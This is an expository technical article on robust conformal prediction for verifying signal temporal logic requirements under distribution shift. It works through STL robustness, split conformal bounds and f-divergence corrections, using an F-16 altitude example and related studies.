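# Robust conformal prediction for signal temporal logic satisfaction under distribution shift

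## Signal temporal logic, conformal prediction and distribution shift

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a sample of past measurements to compute a bound on the next one that holds with a probability the user chooses. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for timed requirements on real-valued trajectories, for example that an aircraft stay above some height for some length of time. Together they bound the probability that a system violates such a requirement, even if the system contains neural networks or other parts that can't be analysed by hand. The sample usually comes from a simulator, though, and the deployed system's trajectories have a somewhat different distribution. Under this distribution shift, the ordinary conformal bound loses its guarantee. Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee for every shift up to a stated size.

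The running example comes from Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*. They simulated an F-16 fighter with 16 state variables and required its height, the only variable they considered, to be at least 60 feet at every time step from 0 to 105. Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues (2018) published the aircraft model as a challenge for verification tools in *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers*. To create a shift of known size, Zhao and colleagues recorded a single simulated flight and added independent Gaussian noise to the height at each step. The noise has a standard deviation of 3 feet under the design distribution $\mathcal{D}_0$ and 3.5 feet under the deployment distribution $\mathcal{D}$. They drew 2000 calibration trajectories from $\mathcal{D}_0$ and accepted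 a failure probability $\delta$ of 0.2.

They call this a simple academic example, and it is, because a real aircraft's errors are not independent noise around one recorded flight. But the experimenter knows both distributions exactly, which never happens with a deployed system, and can therefore check every claim about the shift.

### Formulas and their robustness

An STL formula describes a trajectory $x = (x_0, x_1, \ldots)$ in discrete time. Its smallest parts are predicates. A predicate $\pi$ is true at time $\tau$ when a predicate function $h$ of the state is at least zero. For the F-16 the state $x_\tau$ is the height in feet and $h(x_\tau) = x_\tau - 60$. A short grammar builds all other formulas:

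$$\phi ::= \text{True} \mid \pi \mid \neg\phi' \mid \phi' \wedge \phi'' \mid \phi'\, U_I\, \phi''$$

Here $\neg$ is "not" and $\wedge$ is "and". The until formula $\phi'\, U_I\, \phi''$ holds if $\phi''$ becomes true at some time in the interval $I$, counted from now, and $\phi'$ stays true up to that time. The other common operators are abbreviations. "Eventually", $F_I\phi$, stands for $\text{True}\, U_I\, \phi$, and "always", $G_I\phi$, stands for $\neg F_I \neg\phi$: at no time in the interval does $\phi$ fail. The F-16 requirement is then

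$$\phi = G_{[0,\,105]}\,(x \geq 60).$$

Temporal operators can nest. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) required that whenever a simulated self-driving car strayed 1.25 or more from the centre of its lane, it would begin a 5-second period inside that distance within 5 seconds. The formula for this recovery is $F_{[0,\,5]}\,G_{[0,\,5]}\,(|c| \leq 1.25)$, where $c$ is the deviation from the centre.

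A yes or no discards the margin by which a trajectory passed or failed. Robustness keeps it. It is a real number $\rho^\phi(x,\tau)$ that follows the grammar step by step. A predicate has the value of its predicate function at that time, $h(x_\tau)$, as its robustness, and the formula True has $\infty$. Negation flips the sign. A conjunction takes the minimum of its two parts, since it is only as safe as the weaker one. The until formula needs a little more notation. Write $a_s$ for the robustness of $\phi'$ at time $s$ and $b_s$ for that of $\phi''$. At time $\tau$ the robustness of $\phi'\,U_I\,\phi''$ is then

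$$\sup_{s\,\in\,\tau\oplus I}\ \min\Big(b_s,\ \inf_{\tau<r<s} a_r\Big).$$

The set $\tau \oplus I$ contains the time steps in $I$ shifted by $\tau$. Substituting the abbreviations into the last rule shows that "eventually" takes the largest robustness over the interval and "always" takes the smallest.

Five heights are enough to see the rules at work.

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
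| Height (feet) | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 71 |
| Height − 60 | 15 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Height − 70 | 5 | −2 | −8 | −6 | 1 |

The robustness of $G_{[0,\,4]}(x\geq 60)$ is the smallest number in the third row, which is 2. The aircraft could have flown almost 2 feet lower at every step and still satisfied the formula. The formula $F_{[1,\,4]}(x \geq 70)$ means that the height reaches 70 feet at some time from 1 to 4. Its robustness is the largest of −2, −8, −6 and 1, which is 1. The conjunction of the two formulas has robustness $\min(2,1) = 1$.

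The robustness of the until formula $(x\geq 60)\,U_{[2,\,4]}\,(x\geq 70)$ is the largest value over the possible arrival times. Arrival at time 2 gives $\min(-8, 8) = -8$. Arrival at time 3 gives $\min(-6, 2) = -6$, since the smallest margin above 60 feet at times 1 and 2 is 2. Arrival at time 4 gives $\min(1, 2) = 1$. The largest value is 1, so the trajectory satisfies the formula by one foot. If the height at time 2 were 57 feet instead of 62, the third row would be −3 at that time, and the robustness of the "always" formula, the conjunction and the until formula would all be −3.

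A trajectory satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. Zero robustness is inconclusive, because a predicate with $h = 0$ is true and its negation is false, yet both have robustness zero. Robustness also depends on the units. A formula that combines a height in feet with a speed in metres per second takes the minimum of quantities in different units, and rescaling one predicate function can change the robustness but not its sign.

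Everything that follows assumes bounded formulas, whose time intervals are all finite. A finite trajectory is then enough to determine whether a formula holds, and the formula length $L^\phi$ is the number of steps needed beyond the starting time. Predicates have length 0. Negation leaves the length unchanged, a conjunction has the larger of its two parts' lengths, and $\phi'\,U_I\,\phi''$ has the largest time in $I$ plus the larger of the lengths of $\phi'$ and $\phi''$. The F-16 formula has length 105, so evaluating it requires 106 heights. The nested car formula has length $5 + 5 = 10$. Formula length also determines how far ahead a monitor must predict. At time 100 of the flight, for example, only five heights remain unknown.

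### Split conformal prediction

The method assigns each trajectory a numerical score, which the user can define freely as long as larger means worse. The simplest choice here is the negative of the robustness, $R = -\rho^\phi(X,0)$, because an upper bound on $R$ gives a lower bound on robustness. Monitors that run during the flight instead score each trajectory by how much a forecast overstated its robustness.

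The calibration set consists of $K$ independent trajectories from the design distribution, with scores $R^{(1)},\ldots,R^{(K)}$. If the score involves a learned predictor, the calibration trajectories must be separate from the training trajectories, which is why the method is called split conformal prediction. An older variant, full conformal prediction, uses all the data for both training and calibration but retrains the predictor for every candidate value of the output. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) set it aside because of this retraining in their survey for engineers, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*.

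Sort the $K$ scores from smallest to largest and append $\infty$ as number $K+1$. The bound $C$ is the score at rank

$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where the brackets round up. For a fresh trajectory with score $R^{(0)}$, drawn from the same distribution, it then holds that

$$\text{Prob}\big(R^{(0)} \leq C\big) \geq 1-\delta.$$

In the F-16 example, $K = 2000$ and $\delta = 0.2$, so $p = \lceil 1600.8 \rceil = 1601$. If the 1601st smallest score were −4, then with probability at least 0.8 a new flight from the simulator would stay at least 4 feet above the 60-foot threshold throughout.

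A distribution shift breaks exactly one step of the proof. The proof assumes that $R^{(0)},\ldots,R^{(K)}$ are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering of the indices. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable variables need not be independent. For example, cards dealt from one shuffled pack are exchangeable but dependent.

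Let $q$ be the $p$th smallest of all $K+1$ scores, including the fresh score $R^{(0)}$. The bound $C$ is the $p$th smallest value after replacing $R^{(0)}$ with $\infty$. If $R^{(0)} > q$, the replacement does not change the $p$th smallest value, so $C = q$ and $R^{(0)} > C$. If $R^{(0)} \leq q$, the replacement cannot lower the $p$th smallest value, so $R^{(0)} \leq q \leq C$. Therefore, $R^{(0)} \leq C$ exactly when $R^{(0)} \leq q$.

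At least $p$ of the $K+1$ scores are at most $q$, by the definition of $q$. By exchangeability, each score is equally likely to be among them. The fresh score thus satisfies $R^{(0)} \leq q$ with probability at least $p/(K+1)$, which is at least $1-\delta$ because $p$ was rounded up.

Neither step depends on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the predictor. A poor predictor produces large scores and so a large $C$, which is still valid but of little use. The bound is also tight when the scores have a continuous joint distribution, because coverage then exceeds $1-\delta$ by at most $1/(K+1)$, which is 0.0005 for the F-16.

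If $p$ is larger than $K$, the bound is the appended $\infty$ and carries no information. A finite bound needs $K \geq (1-\delta)/\delta$, which means 4 trajectories for $\delta = 0.2$, 19 for $\delta = 0.05$ and 999 for $\delta = 0.001$. Safety-critical systems often require $\delta$ well below 0.001, and the number of simulator runs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\delta$.

### What the guarantee averages over

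The probability in the guarantee covers the draws of both the calibration set and the new trajectory. If someone repeated the whole procedure many times, each time with 2000 new calibration flights and one new test flight, the bound would hold in at least 80% of the repetitions. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues contains such a test for a simulated robot with noisy sensors. With a target of 0.95 and 500 repetitions, the measured coverage was 0.963 for 100 calibration points, 0.947 for 500 and 0.957 for 1000. The standard error of each figure is about 0.01, so all three agree with the theory.

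An engineer has only one calibration set, however, and the coverage it gives may be above or below the target. If the scores are continuous, coverage conditional on the calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters $K + 1 - \lfloor (K+1)\delta \rfloor$ and $\lfloor (K+1)\delta \rfloor$. For the F-16 these are 1601 and 400, so coverage has a mean of 0.800 and a standard deviation of 0.009. About 95 in 100 calibration sets give coverage between 0.78 and 0.82. With only 100 calibration flights the standard deviation is 0.04, and an engineer could by chance get a bound that covers 72% of flights, with no sign of it in the data.

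Raising the quantile level from $1-\delta$ to $1-\delta+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2K)}$ fixes this. The coverage is then at least $1-\delta$ with probability at least $1-\beta$ over the calibration set. For $K = 2000$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the level rises from 0.8 to 0.834 and the rank from 1601 to 1669.

The guarantee also averages over all the situations the system may face, easy and hard, so a bound can hold often enough overall but fail often in the hard ones. More data does not reduce this averaging. Cairoli, Kuipers and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal quantitative predictive monitoring of stochastic systems with conditional validity*, point out how much this matters when failures are rare. If 3% of trajectories violate the formula and $\delta$ is 0.05, a bound that is wrong on every violating trajectory can still meet its guarantee. They therefore construct intervals that reach the target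 coverage separately on satisfying and on violating trajectories. They also reweight the calibration data towards states close to the current one, which gives approximate coverage within a neighbourhood of each state. Most guarantees in the work on distribution shift are averages over all situations, so a certificate with $\delta = 0.05$ may be wrong more than 5% of the time in the hard ones.

### How conformal prediction reached STL

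Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced STL in a 2004 paper on monitoring continuous signals. Conformal prediction comes from work that Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer collected in a 2005 book. Researchers combined the two in predictive runtime monitoring, where a program watches a running system and tries to forecast violations. In neural predictive monitoring, which Luca Bortolussi, Francesca Cairoli, Nicola Paoletti and others developed from 2019, a neural network classifies the current state as safe or as leading to an unsafe region, and conformal prediction indicates which classifications are reliable. The output is binary, and the requirement has to be a simple reachability property.

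Late in 2022 two groups extended the idea to full STL formulas and to numerical robustness values. Lars Lindemann, Xin Qin, Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and George Pappas posted a preprint on 3 November 2022 and presented the paper at a conference in May 2023. Their monitor observes a trajectory up to the current time, uses a neural network to forecast the remaining states, and uses conformal prediction to bound the forecast error, either for the robustness of the whole formula or for the state at each future step. The forecasting network does not depend on the formula, so it does not need retraining for a new requirement.

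Lindemann and colleagues also used the F-16, with a floor of 750 metres over the next 200 steps, 5680 calibration flights and $\delta = 0.05$. The bound on the whole formula held for 96 of 100 test flights. For the self-driving car they had only 200 calibration runs per controller, and the bound held in 92 to 98 of 100 test runs across two controllers and two formulas. The low figure is consistent with 95% coverage, because with 200 calibration and 100 test runs, a shortfall of three points is about one standard deviation.

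*Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi, 2023) first appeared as a preprint in the same month as Lindemann's. For a given formula, Cairoli et al. trained a model that maps the current state directly to a lower and an upper quantile of the future robustness. Conformal prediction then widens or narrows the interval between the two. The score for each calibration run is the distance from the true robustness to the nearest end of the interval, negative if the robustness fell inside. The monitor moves both ends outward by the conformal bound on that score, or inward if the bound is negative. The interval is wide in states where the future is uncertain and narrow elsewhere. If it lies entirely above zero, the system will probably satisfy the formula; if it contains zero, the result is inconclusive. A new formula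 generally needs a new model, although the method can combine existing monitors for "and" and "or" without retraining.

Both monitors use calibration data from the same distribution they face at runtime, which Lindemann and colleagues state as an assumption. Zhao and colleagues observed that neither guarantee holds if the deployed system follows a different distribution.

### What a shift does to coverage

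Only the exchangeability step of the proof depends on where the fresh score comes from. Replacing $R^{(0)}$ by $\infty$ works for any $R^{(0)}$. But if deployment produces larger scores than the simulator, the fresh score is no longer equally likely to take each of the $K+1$ ranks. It ranks near the top more often, so the probability that $R^{(0)} \leq C$ falls below $p/(K+1)$.

The effect of the F-16 noise can be calculated exactly if the flight is simplified to a level path. Let the score be the largest drop below that path over $n$ time steps. This drop determines the robustness of the "always" formula, so a bound on one gives a bound on the other. Suppose there are enough calibration flights that $C$ equals the true 80% quantile of the score under 3 feet of noise, but the deployed aircraft has 3.5 feet of noise.

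| Number of steps | Bound on the drop (feet) | Coverage, noise 3 feet | Coverage, noise 3.5 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 106 | 8.6 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

For a single step, the wider noise lowers coverage by four points, from 80% to 76%. The bound is $3 \times 0.842 = 2.52$ feet, and under the wider noise the coverage is $\Phi(2.52/3.5) = 0.76$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Over $n$ steps the bound must hold at every step, so with independent noise the coverage is the product of $n$ such terms. A difference in noise that is hard to see in a plot of heights therefore reduces an 80% guarantee to below 50% over the full formula. The last row is an extreme case, because on a flight that climbs and descends, only the steps near the lowest point matter. But in general, longer formulas have more steps at which small simulator errors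 can break the bound.

More simulator runs do not help, because a larger $K$ only brings the bound closer to the wrong quantile. The table already assumes unlimited calibration data. Some shifts do not reduce coverage. If the real aircraft had less noise than the simulated one, the same bound would cover more than 80% of flights, and coverage stays the same under any shift that does not change the distribution of scores.

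Zhao and colleagues measured the loss of coverage on the recorded flight. At time 100, a recurrent neural network trained on 500 design trajectories forecast the last five heights. In each of 50 repetitions, they calibrated on 2000 trajectories from $\mathcal{D}_0$ and tested on 100 from $\mathcal{D}$. The ordinary conformal bound on the whole formula had coverage below the 0.8 target, but a corrected bound reached it.

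The coverage lost under a shift depends on how far apart the two distributions are, so any correction needs an assumption about that distance. Zhao and colleagues assume an upper bound on the distance, the shift budget $\epsilon$, and replace $C$ with the robust quantile, a higher quantile of the same calibration scores. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) restates the method with the same F-16 example and extends it to groups of drones, where the shift may come from a single drone that ignores the common control strategy.

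## Correcting the conformal quantile for a bounded f-divergence

In *Robust Validation* (2020), Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues worked out how high the robust quantile has to be for sets of predicted labels to stay reliable when the test data differ from the training data. The paper was later published in the Journal of the American Statistical Association, and Zhao and colleagues applied its result to STL.

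For a threshold that lies above a fraction $\beta$ of the simulator's scores, let $g(\beta)$ be the smallest fraction of deployment scores that can lie below it if the shift stays within the budget. A threshold with $g(\beta) = 1-\delta$ keeps the promised coverage under every permitted shift. The correction requires finding $g$, inverting it, and accounting for the engineer having only $K$ scores.

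### Measuring the shift

An f-divergence compares two distributions through the ratio of the probabilities they assign. Write $r(x)$ for the ratio $\frac{d\mathcal{D}}{d\mathcal{D}_0}(x)$, which tells how many times more likely the trajectory $x$ is in deployment than in the simulator. If the two distributions agree, $r$ equals 1 everywhere. Choose a convex function $f$ on $[0,\infty)$ with $f(1)=0$. The f-divergence is the average of $f(r)$ over simulator trajectories:

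$$D_f(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}_0) = \int f\!\left(\frac{d\mathcal{D}}{d\mathcal{D}_0}\right) d\mathcal{D}_0.$$

The average of $r$ under $\mathcal{D}_0$ is 1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so $D_f$ is at least $f(1) = 0$. Almost every proof below uses Jensen's inequality again.

Two small cases show how the measure depends on the choice of $f$. In the first, a score can only be 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the simulator and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in deployment. In the second, a sensor fault occurs in 1 of 1000 simulated flights but in 1 of 20 deployed flights, and nothing else changes.

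| Divergence | $f(z)$ | Three-value score | Rare fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert z-1\rvert$ | 0.100 | 0.049 |
| Kullback-Leibler | $z\ln z$ | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Chi-square | $(z-1)^2$ | 0.070 | 2.40 |

Total variation is the easiest to interpret, because it equals the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any event. For the three-value score, that event is "the score is 3", which has probability 0.3 under one distribution and 0.2 under the other. The other two measures penalise large ratios more heavily. The fault is 50 times more common in deployment, and the chi-square divergence squares that ratio. The fault's shift is therefore half as large as the three-value score's shift under total variation, but 34 times as large under chi-square. A small chi-square budget excludes deployments that bring events the simulator almost never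 produces.

Many authors, including Cauchois and colleagues, put a factor of ½ in front of the chi-square function, which halves every value. The Kullback-Leibler values here use natural logarithms. That divergence is not symmetric, and the version needed here averages the logarithm of $r$ over deployed trajectories.

The ratio $r$ exists only if $\mathcal{D}$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $\mathcal{D}_0$, meaning that every event with probability zero in the simulator also has probability zero in deployment. The F-16 example satisfies this condition because Gaussian noise of either size can produce any height. The condition fails in a second experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where a simulated robot arm picks up a box whose two starting coordinates are uniform between 0.4 and 0.6 under $\mathcal{D}_0$, and between 0.41 and 0.61 under $\mathcal{D}$. Nearly 10% of deployed runs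 start from a position that the simulator never produces, so the Kullback-Leibler and chi-square divergences between the starting positions are infinite, however small the displacement. Total variation can be defined from event probabilities alone, without the ratio, and here it is $1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$. Zhao and colleagues used total variation in their experiments, so their calculation still holds even though their formal definition assumes absolute continuity.

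With a budget $\epsilon$ chosen in advance, the permitted deployment distributions form the set

$$P(\mathcal{D}_0) = \{\mathcal{D}' : D_f(\mathcal{D}',\mathcal{D}_0)\leq\epsilon\}.$$

The bound on the f-divergence is the only restriction on the shifted distributions. The set therefore includes physically absurd shifts as well as plausible ones, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.

### The lowest coverage within the budget

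We start with the score distributions and return to trajectories afterwards. Let $\mathcal{R}_0$ be the distribution of the score in the simulator and $\mathcal{R}$ its distribution in deployment, with $D_f(\mathcal{R},\mathcal{R}_0)\leq\epsilon$. For a fixed threshold $c$, let $\beta$ be the probability under $\mathcal{R}_0$ that the score is at most $c$, and let $z$ be the same probability under $\mathcal{R}$.

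A score distribution can change in endless ways, but only the total probability on each side of $c$ matters for coverage. Split the average of $f(r)$ at the threshold. The scores at or below $c$ have probability $\beta$ in the simulator and $z$ in deployment, so the average ratio among them is $u = z/\beta$. By Jensen's inequality, they contribute at least $\beta f(u)$ to the divergence. Above the threshold the average ratio is $v = (1-z)/(1-\beta)$, and the same argument gives a contribution of at least $(1-\beta) f(v)$. Together,

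$$D_f(\mathcal{R},\mathcal{R}_0)\ \geq\ \beta f(u) + (1-\beta) f(v).$$

The right-hand side is the f-divergence between two distributions with only two outcomes, "at most $c$" and "above $c$". It is the smallest f-divergence that can lower coverage from $\beta$ to $z$. Multiplying the probability of every score at or below $c$ by a constant $u$, and that of every score above $c$ by a constant $v$, gives a distribution that attains this minimum, because the ratio of new to original probability is then constant on each side of $c$ and Jensen's inequality becomes an equality.

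So a shift within the budget can lower coverage to $z$ exactly when the two-outcome divergence is at most $\epsilon$. The lowest coverage is the smallest such $z$, with $u$ and $v$ depending on $z$ as above:

$$g(\beta) = \inf\big\{z\in[0,1] : \beta f(u) + (1-\beta) f(v)\leq\epsilon\big\}.$$

Cauchois and colleagues prove the same inequality slightly differently. They replace each score with a fresh simulator score from the same side of the threshold, which doesn't change the coverage and can't increase the divergence.

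The correction depends on $\beta$, $\epsilon$ and $f$, but not on the shape of the score distribution. It is the same whether the scores are altitudes in feet or forecast errors, and whether their distribution has one peak or several. An engineer can therefore calculate it before running any simulations.

For total variation, each of the two terms equals $\tfrac12|z-\beta|$, so their sum is $|z-\beta|$ and

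$$g(\beta) = \max(0,\ \beta-\epsilon).$$

This also follows from the definition in terms of events, because "the score is at most $c$" is an event and its probability can drop by at most $\epsilon$. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, gives the same closed form alongside a correction for the Lévy–Prokhorov distance.

For the chi-square divergence with $f(z) = (z-1)^2$, the two terms are $(z-\beta)^2/\beta$ and $(z-\beta)^2/(1-\beta)$. They add up to $(z-\beta)^2/(\beta(1-\beta))$, which gives

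$$g(\beta) = \max\!\big(0,\ \beta-\sqrt{\epsilon\,\beta(1-\beta)}\big).$$

*Robust Validation* prints this formula with $2\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon$ for the function $(t-1)^2$. The factor of 2 is correct for $\frac{1}{2}(t-1)^2$, which the paper defines a page earlier. The printed formula gives a bound that is valid but larger than necessary.

For the Kullback-Leibler divergence the condition is

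$$z\ln\frac{z}{\beta} + (1-z)\ln\frac{1-z}{1-\beta}\ \leq\ \epsilon,$$

which has no closed solution for $z$. A computer finds it by bisection.

### From required coverage back to a threshold

To get coverage $\tau$ in deployment, the threshold needs a larger coverage in the simulator. The inverse

$$g^{-1}(\tau) = \sup\{\beta\in[0,1] : g(\beta)\leq\tau\}$$

gives that larger value. Without a shift, $g(\beta)=\beta$ and the inverse changes nothing. For total variation, $g^{-1}(\tau) = \min(1,\tau+\epsilon)$. For chi-square, setting $(\beta-\tau)^2 = \epsilon\beta(1-\beta)$ leads to a quadratic equation whose larger root is

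$$g^{-1}(\tau) = \frac{2\tau+\epsilon+\sqrt{\epsilon^2+4\epsilon\tau(1-\tau)}}{2(1+\epsilon)}.$$

For any other divergence, $g^{-1}(\tau)$ is the largest $\beta$ between $\tau$ and 1 at which the two-outcome divergence with $z=\tau$ is within the budget. That divergence grows as $\beta$ moves away from $\tau$, so bisection works too.

The table gives the results for a target of 0.8 under three budgets. The chi-square budget is twice the Kullback-Leibler budget because, for small shifts, the chi-square divergence is about twice as large.

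| Budget | Lowest coverage of an 80% threshold | Simulator coverage needed for 80% in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation 0.142 | 0.658 | 0.942 |
| Kullback-Leibler 0.05 | 0.665 | 0.905 |
| Chi-square 0.10 | 0.674 | 0.896 |

The three budgets can lower the coverage of an uncorrected threshold by similar amounts, between 12.6 and 14.2 points, but total variation requires the largest correction. Under total variation, the loss is 14.2 points at any threshold. Under the other two, the loss shrinks as $\beta$ approaches 1, because scores beyond a high threshold are rare in the simulator and making them common requires large likelihood ratios.

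If the engineer knew the simulator's score distribution $\mathcal{R}_0$ exactly, its quantile at level $g^{-1}(1-\delta)$ would be enough to guarantee coverage of at least $1-\delta$ for every shift within the budget. A lower quantile would not be enough in general, because the two-constant distribution above is a permitted shift and reduces coverage to exactly $g(\beta)$.

### Working with K calibration scores

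The engineer has $K$ scores instead of the whole distribution. Suppose the threshold is the $m$-th smallest score. Its simulator coverage $B$ is random because the threshold depends on the calibration set. The rank argument for ordinary conformal prediction still applies to the simulator and shows that the mean of $B$ is at least $m/(K+1)$.

For a given calibration set, coverage in deployment is at least $g(B)$. The guarantee depends on the average of $g(B)$ over calibration sets, but so far only the average of $B$ is known. The shape of $g$ matters because, if $g$ were concave, calibration sets with low $B$ would lose more coverage than those with high $B$ gained, and the average of $g(B)$ could fall below $g$ of the average of $B$.

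It doesn't, because $g$ is convex. Take two pairs $(\beta_1,z_1)$ and $(\beta_2,z_2)$ that both satisfy the budget, and mix them with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ into $(\bar\beta,\bar z)$. The ratio $\bar z/\bar\beta$ is a weighted average of $z_1/\beta_1$ and $z_2/\beta_2$, with weights $\lambda\beta_1/\bar\beta$ and $(1-\lambda)\beta_2/\bar\beta$. Convexity of $f$ then gives

$$\bar\beta f\!\left(\frac{\bar z}{\bar\beta}\right)\ \leq\ \lambda\beta_1 f\!\left(\frac{z_1}{\beta_1}\right) + (1-\lambda)\beta_2 f\!\left(\frac{z_2}{\beta_2}\right).$$

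The same holds for the outcome "above $c$", so the mixed pair also satisfies the budget. The permitted pairs therefore form a convex region, and its lower edge $g$ is convex. Since $g(0)=0$ and $g$ is never negative, $g$ is also nondecreasing.

Now the argument closes in one line. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over calibration sets,

$$\text{Prob}\big(R^{(0)}\leq R^{(m)}\big)\ \geq\ \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\ \geq\ g(\mathbb{E}[B])\ \geq\ g\!\left(\frac{m}{K+1}\right),$$

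where $R^{(0)}$ is the score of the deployed trajectory and $R^{(m)}$ is the $m$th smallest calibration score. The middle step is Jensen's inequality again, and the last one uses that $g$ does not decrease. Coverage is at least $1-\delta$ if $m/(K+1)$ is at least $g^{-1}(1-\delta)$, so the robust quantile $\tilde C$ is the calibration score at rank

$$\tilde p = \big\lceil (K+1)\,g^{-1}(1-\delta)\big\rceil.$$

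Dividing the rank by $K$ gives the quantile level $(1+1/K)\,g^{-1}(1-\delta)$. If the rank exceeds $K$, the bound is infinite, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

The published theorem assumes that $f(z)/z$ grows without limit, which ensures that deployment places no probability where the simulator has none. The assumption holds for Kullback-Leibler and chi-square but not for total variation, where $f(z)/z$ approaches ½. Zhao and colleagues apply the theorem to total variation anyway. Their result is still correct, and each step can be checked by hand. Coverage drops by at most $\epsilon$ at any threshold, so average coverage is at least $m/(K+1)-\epsilon$.

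### The published chain of levels

The rank above looks simpler than the recipe in the literature. Both Cauchois and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues compute the level through two intermediate failure probabilities:

$$\delta_n = 1-g\big((1+1/K)\,g^{-1}(1-\delta)\big),\qquad \tilde\delta = 1-g^{-1}(1-\delta_n),$$

and then take the quantile of the $K$ scores at level $1-\tilde\delta$. Substituting the left formula into the right one gives

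$$1-\tilde\delta = g^{-1}\Big(g\big((1+1/K)\,g^{-1}(1-\delta)\big)\Big).$$

Where $g$ is strictly increasing, $g^{-1}$ undoes $g$ and the level is $(1+1/K)\,g^{-1}(1-\delta)$, as before. The function $g$ is flat only near zero, where the shift is large enough to destroy all coverage, so $g$ is 0. For total variation, this flat stretch runs from 0 to $\epsilon$. The level $g^{-1}(1-\delta)$ always lies beyond it, because $g$ equals $1-\delta > 0$ at that level. So the chain reduces to the formula above whenever the bound is finite.

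This indirect correction comes from Cauchois and colleagues, who first treat the $K$ scores as if they were the true distribution and take the quantile at level $g^{-1}(1-\delta)$. This reduces coverage by at most about $c/(K+1)$, where $c$ is $g^{-1}(1-\delta)$ times the slope of $g$ at that point. They then lower the failure probability from $\delta$ to $\delta_n$ to make up for the loss. For the Kullback-Leibler budget of 0.05 and a target coverage of 0.8, the slope is about 1.4 and $c$ is about 1.3, so the loss is at most about 0.0006 with 2000 scores and 0.013 with 100.

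If the true divergence $\epsilon^*$ exceeds the budget, the theorem still guarantees coverage of at least the value of $g$ calculated with $\epsilon^*$ at the chosen level. For total variation, this lower bound is the target coverage minus the amount by which the shift exceeds the budget. For example, a threshold built for a budget of 0.142 and a target of 0.8 still covers at least 74.2% if the true total variation is 0.2.

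For a single calibration set, deployment coverage is at least $g(B)$, where $B$ follows the same kind of beta distribution as in the ordinary method.

Cauchois and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, using new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets that other researchers had built by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Classifiers did worse on these test sets than on the originals. Ordinary conformal sets covered the true label for 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images, against a target of 95%, and for 80% of the new ImageNet images, against a target of 90%. Sets corrected with a chi-square budget had higher coverage under each of three ways of estimating the budget from validation data, and were not much larger. This evidence is useful because nobody designed the shift to fit the theory, but each image is a single, independent prediction, so the results are weak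 evidence of how trajectories shift.

### From trajectories to scores

Assumptions about deployment usually concern the system, so the budget applies to trajectories: $D_f(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}_0)\leq\epsilon$. The correction needs a budget on scores. The same budget holds for scores by the data processing inequality, which states that applying the same function to two random variables can't increase the f-divergence between their distributions.

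For total variation this is immediate, since every event about the score, such as "the score exceeds 5", is also an event about the trajectory. The general proof takes a few more lines. Let $R$ be the function that assigns a score to each trajectory, and let $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{R}_0$ be the resulting score distributions. Many trajectories share the same score. Average the ratio $r$ over all simulator trajectories with score $s$:

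$$\bar r(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_0}\big[r(X)\mid R(X)=s\big].$$

This average is the ratio of the deployment score distribution to the simulator score distribution. For any set $A$ of scores, the probability of $A$ in deployment is the simulator average of $r(X)$, with trajectories whose score falls outside $A$ counted as zero. Averaging $r$ first within each score and then across the scores in $A$ gives the same number, so weighting the simulator probabilities of scores by $\bar r$ gives their deployment probabilities.

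Jensen's inequality within each score gives

$$f\big(\bar r(s)\big)\ \leq\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_0}\big[f(r(X))\mid R(X)=s\big].$$

Averaging both sides over $s$ turns the left into $D_f(\mathcal{R},\mathcal{R}_0)$ and the right into $D_f(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}_0)$. Hence

$$D_f(\mathcal{R},\mathcal{R}_0)\ \leq\ D_f(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{D}_0)\ \leq\ \epsilon.$$

For the three-value score, merging the values 1 and 2 into a single outcome gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the simulator and 0.7 and 0.3 in deployment. The Kullback-Leibler divergence falls from 0.032 to 0.028 and the chi-square divergence from 0.070 to 0.063. Total variation stays at 0.1 because merging preserves the event whose probability differs most between the two distributions, a score of 3.

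The proof requires only that $R$ be a measurable function, which means that events about the score have well-defined probabilities. Zhao and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that STL robustness qualifies because, on a finite trajectory in discrete time, it consists of minima and maxima over finitely many predicate values, which are measurable if the predicate functions are. A score that uses a neural forecast also qualifies if the network was trained on separate data, because the network is then a fixed function of the observed part of the trajectory. The same trajectory budget therefore applies to any measurable score, whether it measures the robustness of the whole formula or the worst forecast error over all time steps.

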